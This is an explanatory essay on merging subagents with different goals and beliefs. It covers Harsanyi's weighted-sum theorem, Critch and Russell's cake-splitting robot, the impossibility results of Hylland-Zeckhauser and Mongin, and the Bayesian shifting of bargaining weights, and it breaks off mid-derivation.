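# Merged subagents and shifting bargaining weights: does a compromise between drives stay put?

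## What does it mean to merge subagents, and when does the result act on a weighted sum?

A subagent is a part of an agent, or a party to a merger, that has its own goals and beliefs. Hunger and caution in one animal can count as subagents, and so can two companies that are about to merge. Merging subagents means creating one agent that acts for all of them, following a plan they have all agreed to. Researchers in welfare economics, decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason) have studied what the merged agent must look like if no other plan would be better for one subagent without being worse for another.

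*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), by the economist John Harsanyi, shows that under conditions that look mild, a merged agent behaves as if it maximised a fixed weighted sum of its subagents' own valuations of outcomes. Most later work starts from this result. Harsanyi had a society and its members in mind, but the same algebra applies to drives in one head and to machines. The forum post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* discusses AI systems that merge by combining their utility functions, an idea it dates to 2009 at the latest.

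### One walker, two drives

A walker wakes in a mountain hut wanting to reach the summit but also to stay warm and dry. We can treat these drives as two subagents, the climbing subagent and the comfort subagent. The walker has only one body, so the subagents need a single plan for the day.

A subagent's utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the subagent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the climbing subagent's utility is 10 for the summit, 6 for a forest path and 0 for a day in the hut, whatever the weather. The comfort subagent's utility is 10 for anything the walker does on a dry day. In rain it is 0 for the summit, 7 for the forest path, where the trees keep off most of the water, and 10 for the hut.

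Each subagent also has a prior, the probabilities it holds before the merged agent observes anything. Here both put the chance of rain at one half. At dawn the walker looks at the sky, which reliably shows whether rain is coming. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do after every possible history of observations and actions. The only history is one look at the sky, so a policy picks one action for a clear sky and one for a grey sky. With three actions available, there are nine policies.

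A policy is Pareto optimal, or efficient, when no change to it would raise one subagent's expected utility without lowering another's. Three of the nine policies are efficient. The other six don't go to the summit on a clear day, and changing them to do so would make the climbing subagent better off without making the comfort subagent worse off.

| Policy | Climbing subagent | Comfort subagent | Weighted sum, weights ½ and ½ |
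|---|---|---|---|
| Summit whatever the sky | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Summit if clear, forest path if rain | 8 | 8.5 | 8.25 |
| Summit if clear, hut if rain | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

The last column uses weights. A subagent's weight is the factor that multiplies its expected utility when the merged agent compares policies, and the weights always sum to 1. With equal weights, the forest plan is best. If the climbing subagent's weight rises above 7/11, about 0.64, the merged agent heads for the summit in any weather, and if it falls below 1/3, the merged agent waits out the rain in the hut. Each efficient policy therefore has a range of weights for which it is the best choice. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers used here, as a drawing can show.

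### The geometry of mixing

Each policy can be drawn as a point whose horizontal coordinate is the climbing subagent's expected utility and whose vertical coordinate is the comfort subagent's. The three efficient policies are at (10, 5), (8, 8.5) and (5, 10). The merged agent can also use mixed policies, in which it tosses a possibly biased coin to choose which plan to follow. Expected utility is an average, so the expected utility of a mixture is the same mixture of the expected utilities. A fair coin between two policies gives the midpoint of the line segment joining their points, and a biased coin gives a point nearer one end. The set of achievable points therefore contains the whole line segment between any two of its members, which means it is convex. Here the set is a polygon, and the efficient points make up its upper right edge, called the frontier.

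For any efficient point e, the points that are better than e for both subagents form an open quadrant that extends up and to the right without end. No achievable point lies in this quadrant, since otherwise e would not be efficient. The quadrant and the achievable set are both convex, and a straight line separates any two convex sets in the plane that do not overlap. That line passes through e and can be written as w₁x + w₂y = c, with the quadrant on the side where w₁x + w₂y is larger. Since the quadrant extends without end in both directions, neither w₁ nor w₂ can be negative. Every achievable point lies on the other side, where w₁x + w₂y is at most c. Since e reaches c, it maximises this weighted sum.

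Conversely, if both weights are positive, whatever maximises the sum is efficient, because any change that helped one subagent without hurting the other would raise the sum. This can fail if one weight is zero. If all the weight is on comfort, for example, a day in the hut under a blue sky scores as well as a day on the summit.

The argument depends on allowing random mixtures of plans, though the merged agent often has no reason to toss a coin. A fair toss between "summit whatever the sky" and "hut if rain" yields (7.5, 7.5), but the forest plan, at (8, 8.5), is better for both subagents. Where the frontier bulges outwards, a good compromise is better than a lottery between extremes.

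### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument so far concerns one choice of policy. Harsanyi's theorem is about a merged agent's whole ranking of options, and it delivers one set of weights that works for all of them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a clean modern statement. Take a finite group and a finite set of outcomes, and let a lottery be any assignment of probabilities to those outcomes. Suppose that:

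- each member of the group ranks the lotteries in accordance with the axioms of expected utility theory;
- the merged agent's ranking obeys the same axioms;
- if every member finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, the merged agent does too, and if in addition some member strictly prefers A, so does the merged agent (the strong ex ante Pareto condition, where ex ante means judged before anyone knows how the lottery turns out).

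Then there are positive weights such that the merged agent ranks every lottery p by

U(p) = w₁E₁(p) + w₂E₂(p) + … + wₙEₙ(p),

where Eᵢ(p) is member i's expected utility from p. Everyone ranks the same lotteries, with the same probabilities in them. That is where the theorem presupposes shared beliefs.

The proof uses the same drawing. If two lotteries land on the same point, every subagent is indifferent between them, so by the Pareto condition the merged agent is too. Its expected utility therefore depends only on the point. Halfway between two points, its expected utility is halfway between its values at the two points. Since the set of points is convex, this makes expected utility a weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The lines of indifference are straight and parallel, and their slope gives the ratio of the weights. By the Pareto condition,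 expected utility rises whenever one coordinate rises and the other stays fixed, so both weights are positive.

If two subagents have identical or exactly opposite preferences, no lottery makes one better or worse off while leaving the other indifferent, so the weights are no longer unique. The theorem is not in doubt, but Harsanyi left some of the assumptions he needed implicit, as Greaves notes, and later authors supplied them. M. D. Resnik published a paper on a restriction to the theorem in 1983, and Fishburn's *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* followed in 1984. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) lists thirteen extensions and variations between 1979 and 2005.

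The most important condition is that the merged agent has a single expected-utility ranking. Some sensible-looking arrangements lack one. For example, the walker's two subagents might start from a default plan and change it only when neither of them loses by the change. They could then stay with a default of going to the summit in any weather, or with a default of going to the hut in rain. Each plan maximises some weighted sum, but the weights depend on the default, so no fixed weights describe the arrangement as a whole. The forum post *Why Not Subagents?* recalls that a market of utility-maximising traders likewise leaves nothing for an outsider to exploit, yet maximises no utility function, because its preferences are incomplete. Subagents who each keep a veto have not merged in Harsanyi's sense, even if they coexist peacefully.

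Real mergers won't respect unanimity exactly, either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows how much of the theorem survives when they nearly do. Consider the condition that whenever no subagent ranks y above x, the merged agent's utility for x is at least its utility for y minus ε. This holds if and only if some weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, with no negative weights and a constant added, stays within ε/2 of the merged agent's utility for every option. The bound is ε/2 because the gap between the merged utility and the weighted sum varies by at most ε across options, so a suitable constant can centre the gap on zero.

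One of Nascimento's examples has three outcomes. One subagent cares only about getting the first, and the other only about avoiding it, so both are indifferent between the second and third. Suppose the merged agent's utilities for the three outcomes are 0, 0.9 and 1. It prefers the third to the second although neither subagent does, which violates the Pareto condition by 0.1. Its utilities are still within 0.05 of a weighted sum that counts only the subagent who dislikes the first outcome. If its utility for the second outcome is 0 instead, the violation is as large as the whole range of its utilities, and no weighted sum fits better than a constant. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is small compared with that range. It also covers only failures of the Pareto condition, because Nascimento still assumes that the merged agent maximises expected utility.

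### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Any positive pair satisfies the conditions, so the walker who climbs in all weathers and the walker who stays in whenever it rains qualify equally as merged agents. The weights have to come from something else, such as bargaining or a principle of fairness.

The weights have no meaning apart from the scales of the utilities they multiply, because a utility function is unique only up to its zero point and its unit. If we multiply the climbing subagent's numbers by ten, so that the summit scores 100 and the forest path 60, its preferences among lotteries don't change. But with equal weights the three plans now score 52.5, 44.25 and 30, so the merged agent climbs in the rain. It returns to the forest plan only if the climbing subagent's weight drops below 7/47, about 0.15, and the weight equivalent to the old one half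 is 1/11. Greaves accepts the consequence for ethics, which is that Harsanyi's theorem supports weighted utilitarianism. Harsanyi's formula can always be written as an unweighted sum by choosing suitable scales, but that only hides the weights in the scales. John Weymark had already used the label "weighted utilitarianism" in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

Harsanyi thought equal weights followed from rationality. In a passage quoted in the forum essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he imagines someone judging a society with an equal chance of occupying each person's place in it, and concludes that a rational judge would maximise the average of everyone's utilities. This thought experiment transfers badly to a single mind, because it is hard to say what an equal chance of being the walker's wish to stay dry would mean. It also requires that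 the utilities already share a scale.

A more mechanical way to fix the scale is to set each subagent's worst option at 0 and its best at 1, then add. Peitler and Schlag derive this rule from the expected-utility axioms, a strong Pareto condition and anonymity (it must not matter who holds which preferences), together with limits on which options may influence the ranking. One version of the rule normalises over the options on the menu, and the other over everything possible in the setting. In the walker example, the climbing subagent's expected utility runs from 0 to 10 over all nine policies, and the comfort subagent's from 5 to 10. The normalised sums are 1 for the summit in any weather and 1.5 for each of the other two efficient plans, which therefore tie. If the six wasteful policies are removed from the menu, the climbing subagent's range shrinks to between 5 and 10, and the forest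 plan wins with 1.3 against 1 for each of its rivals. The compromise therefore depends on whether the menu includes policies that no one would ever follow. Normalising over all possible options stops the menu from having that effect, but someone must then decide what counts as possible.

Amartya Sen and Weymark raised a different objection, that the numbers may not measure well-being. The forest path gets a 6 because the climbing subagent is indifferent between having it for certain and a 60% chance of the summit with a 40% chance of the hut. That describes the subagent's attitude to risk, and doesn't show that the forest path is six tenths as good for it as the summit. Squaring the numbers gives 100, 36 and 0, which keeps the outcomes in the same order but no longer predicts choices among lotteries. If well-being followed the squared numbers, a sum of the original ones would not be a sum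 of well-being, and Harsanyi would not have vindicated utilitarianism as its founders meant it. Harsanyi answered that adding up such utilities while refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he missed Sen's point but was right to be unmoved by it. She argues that words like "well-being" did not pick out one exact quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi had no earlier measure to confuse with his own, and the dispute is only about words.

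The objection is weaker for a merger than it is in ethics. Subagents who agree to a policy care how the merged agent will act, and the weighted sum describes that whether or not the numbers measure well-being. The objection applies again if someone reads a weight as a fair share, or says that a subagent with weight 0.3 gets 30% of what it wants.

### The problem of the cake

The walker's frontier bulges, so the merged agent has a real compromise available. In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo made an argument from a case where the frontier has no bulge at all. He had sketched a theory in which agents consist of subagents that cooperate and compete, and he doubted that a weighted sum was the right account of how they combine. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the amount of cake they eat. If Alice gets the share s and has weight w, the weighted sum is

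ws + (1 − w)(1 − s) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)s.

For any w above one half, the weighted sum rises with s, and Alice gets the whole cake. Below one half, Bob gets it. At exactly one half, the sum is the same for every split, so the merged agent is indifferent, and the smallest extra incentive would lead it to give one of them everything. Alice and Bob would each refuse a deal that favours the other, and Ngo thought the indifferent agent too fragile to rely on. The merged agent cannot value a coin toss for the cake either, because an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery over two options to both of the options. Ngo concluded that the model doesn't let Alice and Bob build fairness into the merged agent. Peter Diamond made the same objection to Harsanyi in 1967, and Greaves cites him among those who doubt that the expected-utility axioms suit an overall ranking.

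Several readers replied that the theorem can handle this case. One argued that two agents who merge will want a point on the frontier, since otherwise a different merger would be better for both. They bargain over which point to choose, but the mergers that reach the frontier are exactly those that produce an expected-utility maximiser. The merger involves no randomness where the frontier curves, but where it is flat, the two agents toss a coin once, at the outset, to decide which maximiser to become, with the odds set to reach the point they bargained for.

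Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a doctoral student in computer science, asked why Alice and Bob would need a coin even then, since they could merge into an agent whose weights match the slope of the flat stretch. The answer was that this agent would be indifferent between all the points on the stretch, so neither Alice nor Bob could be sure of getting the half they had bargained for.

Where the frontier is flat, the weights fix its slope but not the split, so the agreement must also specify the split, either by a coin flip or, since cake is divisible, by cutting it. The fragility that worried Ngo also depends on whether the two agree on the weights or the split first. Suppose a quirk of the recipe makes Alice's slice yield 1% more when she gets it. The frontier is now a straight line from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1), and an agent already committed to equal weights gives her the whole cake. But cutting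 the cake in half gives (0.505, 0.5), which is still on the frontier and corresponds to a weight on Alice of 1/2.01, slightly under one half. Parties who choose the point first and derive the weights from it lose nothing to the quirk, while those who set the weights before they know the frontier's shape may end up giving everything to one of them.

Two agents with strictly linear utilities can also both prefer, in advance, a policy that leaves one of them with nothing. Another reader pointed out that someone with a truly linear taste for cake would accept double or nothing with a little extra on top. Suppose a budget buys two cakes for whichever agent is cheaper to supply or one for the other, and each has an even chance of being the cheaper. A merged agent with equal weights spends the whole budget on the cheaper one, so each expects one cake. If they split the budget evenly instead, each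 gets one cake in the good case and half a cake in the bad one, or three quarters on average. With diminishing returns, such as when utility is the square root of the share, the merged agent divides the cake between them. If Alice's weight is w, the weighted sum is highest when she gets w²/(w² + (1 − w)²) of the cake, which is half when the weights are equal and about 69% when her weight is 0.6.

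Ngo granted these points about the idealised case but objected that the scheme tempts each side to exaggerate how hard its cake is to make, and tempts whoever learns that no more cake is coming to walk out. Sudhir thought this confused mechanisms with outcomes. A weighted sum describes the outcome of an efficient merger without specifying how the parties reach it, and nobody proposes to carry out a merger by asking people for their utilities and trusting their answers. Markets with perfect competition, no transaction costs and no hidden information reach efficient outcomes without anyone reporting their utilities.

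Ngo also had a reply to the argument from the frontier, and it shows the limit of the theorem more exactly than the cake example does. He considered parties who can only make mergers they can construct out of existing agents. A married couple could in principle reach the frontier if one spouse made every decision and faithfully counted the other's interests. Few people would agree to that, because nothing would hold the deciding spouse to it, so each keeps some power and both accept decisions that are sometimes inconsistent. Such a couple knowingly rejects the Pareto condition, and for good reason. Nascimento's bound does not apply to them either, because it requires a merged agent with a single utility function, and they have chosen not to create one.

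## Why does a fixed weighted sum fail when the subagents hold different beliefs?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the subagents share the same beliefs, as the walker's two drives did. But subagents with different goals often have different beliefs too. When two companies merge, for example, one may expect the market to grow while the other expects it to shrink. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses an example about a cake to show that when beliefs differ, an agent with fixed weights can miss a policy that every subagent would prefer.

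### A bet on the colour

Alice and Bob jointly own a robot that will divide a cake for them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. Each cares only about their own share, and values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Unlike in Ngo's example, half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one, which gives them a reason to share. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice thinks it has a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green, and Bob thinks the reverse. They have to agree on a policy before anyone sees the cake, and the robot will see the colour before it acts.

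A robot that always cuts the cake in half gives Alice and Bob 20 each. A colour policy instead gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this policy. Bob is 90% sure it is green, so he also expects 27, and both prefer the colour policy. Compared with an even split, Alice gives up her half of a green cake, an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and gets Bob's half of a red cake, an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Her net gain is 7, and Bob's calculation is the same with the colours exchanged.

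The bet makes sense only if Alice and Bob still disagree after negotiating. Alice knows that Bob is 90% sure of green, Bob knows that she is 90% sure of red, and neither changes their mind. Critch (2017), in an earlier paper on the same problem, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, stresses the importance of this assumption, since people who bargain normally learn from each other's positions. He supposes that they have finished learning and still disagree. If Alice and Bob instead both moved to 50%, the colour policy would be worth 15 to each of them, and they would cut the cake in half.

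### Why no fixed weight will do

Suppose that the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, with a fixed weight r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob. The colour doesn't change anyone's utility, so the three actions have the same scores whether the cake is red or green:

- the whole cake to Alice scores 30r;
- half each scores 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20;
- the whole cake to Bob scores 30(1 − r).

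The colour policy gives Alice everything when the cake is red, which is a best action only if r is at least 2/3. It gives Bob everything when the cake is green, which is a best action only if r is at most 1/3. No value of r satisfies both conditions.

Critch and Russell prove the stronger result that every fixed-weight policy is worse than the colour policy for at least one of the two people, judged by that person's own beliefs. Their proof goes through the possible weights.

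| Alice's weight r | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Either splits or gives Bob everything | 0 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Either splits or gives Alice everything | 20 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| *Colour policy* | *Red to Alice, green to Bob* | *27* | *27* |

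Ties matter because a robot that is indifferent between two actions could use the colour to choose between them and still maximise its weighted sum. At r = 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob both score 20, while giving it all to Alice scores 10. Suppose the robot gives Bob everything with probability q₁ when the cake is red and q₂ when it is green, and otherwise splits. Alice then expects 20(1 − 0.9q₁ − 0.1q₂), which is at most 20, reached when the robot always splits. (Critch and Russell's printed proof puts this maximum at q = 1 instead of q = 0, a slip that doesn't affect the result.) So Alice expects less than 27, and at r = 2/3 so does Bob.

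A fixed-weight robot can still be efficient by using the colour to break ties. At r = 1/3, it may split a red cake and give a green one to Bob. This efficient policy is worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob. But the robot can't reach the efficient policy that treats the two alike. Any weight strictly between 1/3 and 2/3 leaves both worse off than the colour policy would.

The geometric argument about the walker, by which any efficient policy maximises some weighted sum, still holds if each subagent's expected utility uses its own probabilities. Critch and Russell state it in that form, as a lemma for their main result. With equal weights, the colour policy scores 27, always splitting scores 20, and always giving the cake to the same person scores 15. So equal weights select the colour policy when the robot compares whole policies in advance, and the even split when it compares actions after seeing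 the cake.

When the subagents share beliefs, the two methods agree. A policy's score is then an average, over the colours, of the score of its action for each colour, so the best policy takes the best action for each colour. When their beliefs differ, there is no such common average. If the robot compares policies in advance with equal weights, what it does with a red cake counts at 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and the reverse holds for a green cake. To keep following the policy it chose after it sees the colour, the robot has to shift weight toward the person who thought that colour more probable.

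### Why an irrelevant colour becomes relevant

If either Alice or Bob owned the robot alone, it would give its owner the cake whatever the colour. The colour matters only when they own the robot together. Critch and Russell compare this to a bet on trivia. Neither Alice nor Bob would base an important decision on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, but they might still bet $100 on it. Whoever holds the stakes then needs to know Jackson's birth year to decide who gets the money.

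The cake's colour lets Alice and Bob make the same kind of trade. Each gives up cake in a case they consider unlikely for more cake in a case they consider likely, so each expects to gain. Any other observation they disagreed about as strongly would work equally well, provided that the robot could make it and they agreed on the terms beforehand, because once everyone has seen a red cake, Bob has no reason to offer Alice his half.

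The disagreement also has to be large enough to make up for the loss from unequal shares. If each person assigns probability p to their own colour, the colour policy is worth 30p to each, which exceeds 20 only when p is above 2/3. At 60%, they would both prefer to split the cake. The threshold is this high because the robot has only three ways to divide the cake. Suppose it could cut the cake anywhere, and each person's utility rose smoothly with their share. Starting from an even split, the robot could shift a crumb toward Alice if the cake is red and toward Bob if it is green. Each would expect to gain a crumb with probability p and lose one with probability 1 − p. For a small enough crumb, both expect to benefit whenever p is above one half, so even a slight disagreement would make the colour relevant.

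### One belief and one utility function

Critch and Russell's robot had fixed weights but no opinion of its own about the colour. Giving it one wouldn't help, since the probability of red doesn't affect its best action once it has seen the cake. Replacing the weighted sum with another utility function wouldn't help either. Work in economics and statistics between 1979 and 1995 showed that an agent with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can respect every preference that Alice and Bob share only by siding entirely with one of them.

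The core of the argument needs only two people and two states of the world. Compare the colour policy with its reverse, which gives a red cake to Bob and a green one to Alice. The colour policy is worth 27 to each of them and the reverse only 3, so they agree on which is better. Now let the merged agent put probability p on red, and let its utility be a when Alice gets the whole cake and b when Bob does. It prefers the colour policy to the reverse when

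pa + (1 − p)b > pb + (1 − p)a, that is, when (2p − 1)(a − b) > 0.

The two factors must have the same sign, so the merged agent either considers red more likely and prefers that Alice get the cake, or considers green more likely and prefers that Bob get it. Respecting even this one shared preference requires siding with the same person on both the facts and the goal. An agent that gives red a probability of one half, or has no preference about who gets the cake, is indifferent between the two policies.

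*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob's differences in belief and taste cancel out, so they rank the two policies the same way for opposite reasons.

Adopting one subagent's beliefs and giving its utility somewhat more weight is not enough either. Suppose the merged agent adopts Alice's 90% for red and gives her utility a weight of 0.7. It then values a whole cake for Alice at 21, an even split at 20 and a whole cake for Bob at 9. It values the colour policy at 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 9 = 19.8, so it prefers the even split, although Alice and Bob each prefer the colour policy by 7. A heavier weight on Alice would fix this comparison but still get others wrong.

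Let the options be plans that assign a lottery over the three divisions to each colour. Everyone agrees about the odds of the lotteries, so the drawing behind Harsanyi's theorem still works when each axis shows a person's expected utility by their own beliefs. If the merged agent respects shared preferences, its expected utility is a weighted sum of the two, with weights α for Alice and β for Bob, plus a constant. Write u for the merged agent's utility function, u_A for Alice's and u_B for Bob's. Varying only what happens to a red cake, and then only what happens to a green one, gives two equations, again up to constants:

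- red: p·u = 0.9α·u_A + 0.1β·u_B
- green: (1 − p)·u = 0.1α·u_A + 0.9β·u_B

Multiplying the red equation by 9 and subtracting the green one cancels Bob's terms and leaves (10p − 1)·u = 8α·u_A. Multiplying the green equation by 9 and subtracting the red one gives (9 − 10p)·u = 8β·u_B. If α and β are both positive, u is a rescaled version of both Alice's utility and Bob's, which is impossible because theirs are not rescaled versions of each other. One of the weights must therefore be zero. If it is Bob's, the second result requires p = 0.9 and the first makes u a rescaled version of Alice's utility, so the merged agent is a copy of Alice.

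In the working paper *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), Mongin proves that the merged probabilities must be a weighted combination of the members' probabilities, and the merged utility a weighted combination of their utilities. If the merged agent puts red at 50% and weights the two utilities equally, its expected utility is the average of four terms: Alice's utility by Alice's beliefs, Bob's by Bob's, Alice's by Bob's beliefs, and Bob's by Alice's. Neither person holds the last two combinations of tastes and beliefs, which is another way to see why averaging fails. For the colour policy the four terms are 27, 27, 3 and 3, which average 15, while the even split gets 20 on each.

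The compromise would be unobjectionable if Alice and Bob were joined by Carol, who expects a red cake and wants Bob to have it, and Dan, who expects a green one and wants Alice to have it. The four would no longer agree on the colour policy, which is worth only 3 to Carol and to Dan. The merged agent that puts red at 50% and weights the utilities equally would maximise the plain average of all four members' expected utilities, so it would respect every preference they share. The impossibility therefore depends on which beliefs and tastes are paired in the same person.

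### What the theorems prove

The first general result came from the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, consider procedures for turning the members' beliefs and values into those of a group. They assume that

- the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values;
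- when all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too;
- the decisions that come out are always Pareto optimal.

They prove that only dictatorial procedures for combining beliefs meet these conditions, so the group always adopts one member's probabilities. Separating beliefs from values rules out a procedure that relies on Alice's beliefs about the colour because of what she wants.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish showed in 1989 that the problem arises even with a single pair of people, without assuming a procedure that works for every possible group. Mongin describes their result as a two-person version of his own theorems in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, and gives a sharp form of it. It applies if the two people have different probabilities and neither's utility function is a rescaled version of the other's, with or without its sign reversed. A merged agent with one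 set of probabilities and one utility function that shares every strict preference on which they agree must then have exactly the preferences of one of them.

The result is worse under Harsanyi's strong Pareto condition, which also covers cases where one person is indifferent. Alice is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the whole cake and a 1/3 chance of none, since both are worth 20 to her. Bob prefers the even split, because the lottery is worth only 10 to him. The condition therefore requires a merged agent to prefer the even split. Even a copy of Alice fails, because it would be indifferent, so no merged agent meets the condition.

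Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) extends the result to groups of any size. It uses Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty, under which a person's preferences among acts determine both their probabilities and their utilities, without lotteries of known odds. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* restates the theorems with lotteries and a finite number of states, which makes the proofs easier. Its motivating example is an insurer who asks a panel of experts which policy to sell, and who knows how the experts rank the options but not the probabilities they assign.

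With more than two people, Mongin's result requires their views to be independent, not just different. Probabilities are independent when no member's are a weighted sum of the others', where weights may be negative. Utilities are independent when no member's are such a sum plus a constant. If the probabilities are independent, a merged agent that respects shared strict preferences must adopt one member's utility function, which rules out compromise over goals. If the utilities are independent, it must adopt one member's probabilities, which rules out compromise over facts. If both are independent, it copies one member entirely. These results don't apply to the group with Carol and Dan, because its four members have only two distinct beliefs and two distinct utility functions among them.

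Exactly opposite tastes are another exception. If half a cake were worth 15, Alice's gain would always be Bob's loss, and weights of 10 for Alice and 1 for Bob would yield a merged agent with Alice's utility function and a probability of about 99% for red. This agent is more confident of red than Alice is, and it meets even the strong Pareto condition. But it is hardly a compromise, because it does not pursue Bob's goal, and including his belief only moved the merged belief further from his own.

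A fixed weighted sum can fail even when both subagents lean the same way. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 80% sure, and both think a spinner has a 60% chance of landing in a marked sector. Alice gives the combined event "red, and the spinner lands in the sector" a probability of 54%, and Bob gives it 48%, so they disagree about whether it is more likely than not. Mongin shows that under Savage's axioms, any two different sets of probabilities disagree in this way about some event, because events can always be divided finely enough. Both Alice and Bob would rather give her the cake if the event happens and him the cake if it doesn't than do the reverse. They would like an even split better than either plan, so a merged agent that misranked the two might never act on the mistake. The theorems concern the whole ranking of plans, so small disagreements can violate their conditions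 without changing what the merged agent does.

The impossibility depends on the condition that the merged agent's utility for an outcome doesn't vary with the state in which the outcome occurs. Mongin shows that without this restriction the impossibility disappears, because adding up the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own beliefs, gives a ranking that the remaining axioms allow. In the example of Alice and Bob, such an agent would value Alice having cake more when the cake is red. But its choices would no longer reveal its beliefs, because an agent that cares nine times as much about red cakes as about green ones behaves just like an agent that considers red nine times as likely. Mongin doesn't accept this as a solution, since a theory in which nobody can identify an agent's probabilities is hardly a theory of belief. When he adds enough structure to identify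 them, the impossibility returns for any set of states in which the members' tastes differ enough.

A merger of subagents with different beliefs therefore cannot keep both the full Pareto condition and fixed weights. According to Mongin, most economists would drop the Pareto condition and keep a merged agent with one belief and one utility function. Others, such as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, weaken the condition so that it no longer covers bets like the one on the cake. Critch and Russell keep the condition in full. Their robot judges each action for Alice by her beliefs and for Bob by his, and it shifts their weights as observations come in.

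## How do the weights move, step by step?

The robot that shares out the cake has to favour whoever predicted the colour better, and Critch and Russell prove by exactly how much. After each observation, the merged agent multiplies each subagent's weight by the probability that subagent had given to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Critch had already proved a version of this on his own. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gave a cleaner proof and added a small experiment.

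### One robot, two models of the world

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model of acting step by step with incomplete information. At each step, the agent receives an observation that depends on the current state of the world, which the agent may not see in full. The agent then chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action. The process stops after a fixed number of steps. A POMDP specifies the probabilities of the states and observations, and a utility function that assigns a number to the whole sequence of states.

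Critch and Russell give each subagent, Alice and Bob, its own POMDP, which contains the probabilities that subagent believes in and its utility function. The two POMDPs must share the same actions, possible observations and number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. Everything else can differ, even the list of possible states. For example, one of two merging companies might model its competitors in detail while the other tracks only prices. Unlike in most work on reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward), a subagent's utility need not be a sum of rewards collected along the way.

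Once Alice and Bob have fixed a policy, each of their POMDPs gives a probability for every possible course of events. This is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each observation, each action under the policy, and each new state. Both of them know the policy, so the factors for the robot's actions are the same in both products. Only the factors for states and observations can differ. P₁(o) is the probability Alice gives to the observations so far, given the actions the robot has taken, and P₂(o) is the probability Bob gives to them.

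### The hidden variable

An efficient policy maximises w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ for some weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ and E₂ are the two people's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. The proof of the control theorem rewrites this sum as the expected score of one agent in one imaginary world.

Suppose that, before anything else happens, a coin toss sets a variable B to 1 with probability w₁ or to 2 with probability w₂, and B never changes afterward. If B = 1, the world works as Alice believes and the robot's score is Alice's utility. If B = 2, the world works as Bob believes and the score is Bob's utility. The robot knows the probabilities but never sees B. This set-up is itself a POMDP, in which a state consists of the value of B and a state of Alice's or Bob's world.

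A policy's expected score in this mixture is w₁ times its expected utility for Alice plus w₂ times its expected utility for Bob. A policy is efficient exactly when it maximises this sum for some weights, which makes it optimal for the mixture at those weights. Solving a single POMDP therefore gives an efficient merger. Desai and colleagues point out that the construction generalises a standard technique in Bayesian reinforcement learning, where an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in treats the environment's identity as a hidden part of the state.

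The word "exactly" needs care when a weight is zero, because putting all the weight on comfort can select a day in the hut under a blue sky. Desai and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a policy as Pareto optimal unless some other policy is strictly better for both subagents. They also correct the definition of the mixture in the 2017 papers, which multiplied by the probability of B a second time at every observation.

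The merged agent now has a single prior and a single utility function, which the impossibility theorems seemed to rule out. The theorems don't apply because the utility of an outcome varies with the state, which is the exception Mongin disliked. B is part of the state, and a whole cake for Alice is worth 30 when B = 1 and nothing when B = 2. The agent has beliefs about B even though B doesn't exist. Critch calls it a fiction that ties what is to what ought to be, because either Alice is right about the world and her utility is the one to pursue, or the same holds for Bob. He adds that a person whose mind worked roughly like this might experience a change of weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

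### From Bayes' rule to the control theorem

In 1957 the mathematician Richard Bellman described a property of optimal policies that reduces the problem to one decision at a time. After any history that an optimal policy can lead to, its next action maximises expected utility given that history and given how the policy will continue. In the mixture, the robot doesn't know B, so after a history h the expected utility of an action a is an average over the two values:

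P(B = 1 | h) × E₁(a | h) + P(B = 2 | h) × E₂(a | h).

Here E₁(a | h) is what Alice expects from the action, by her own beliefs, once she has taken the same history into account. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities of B:

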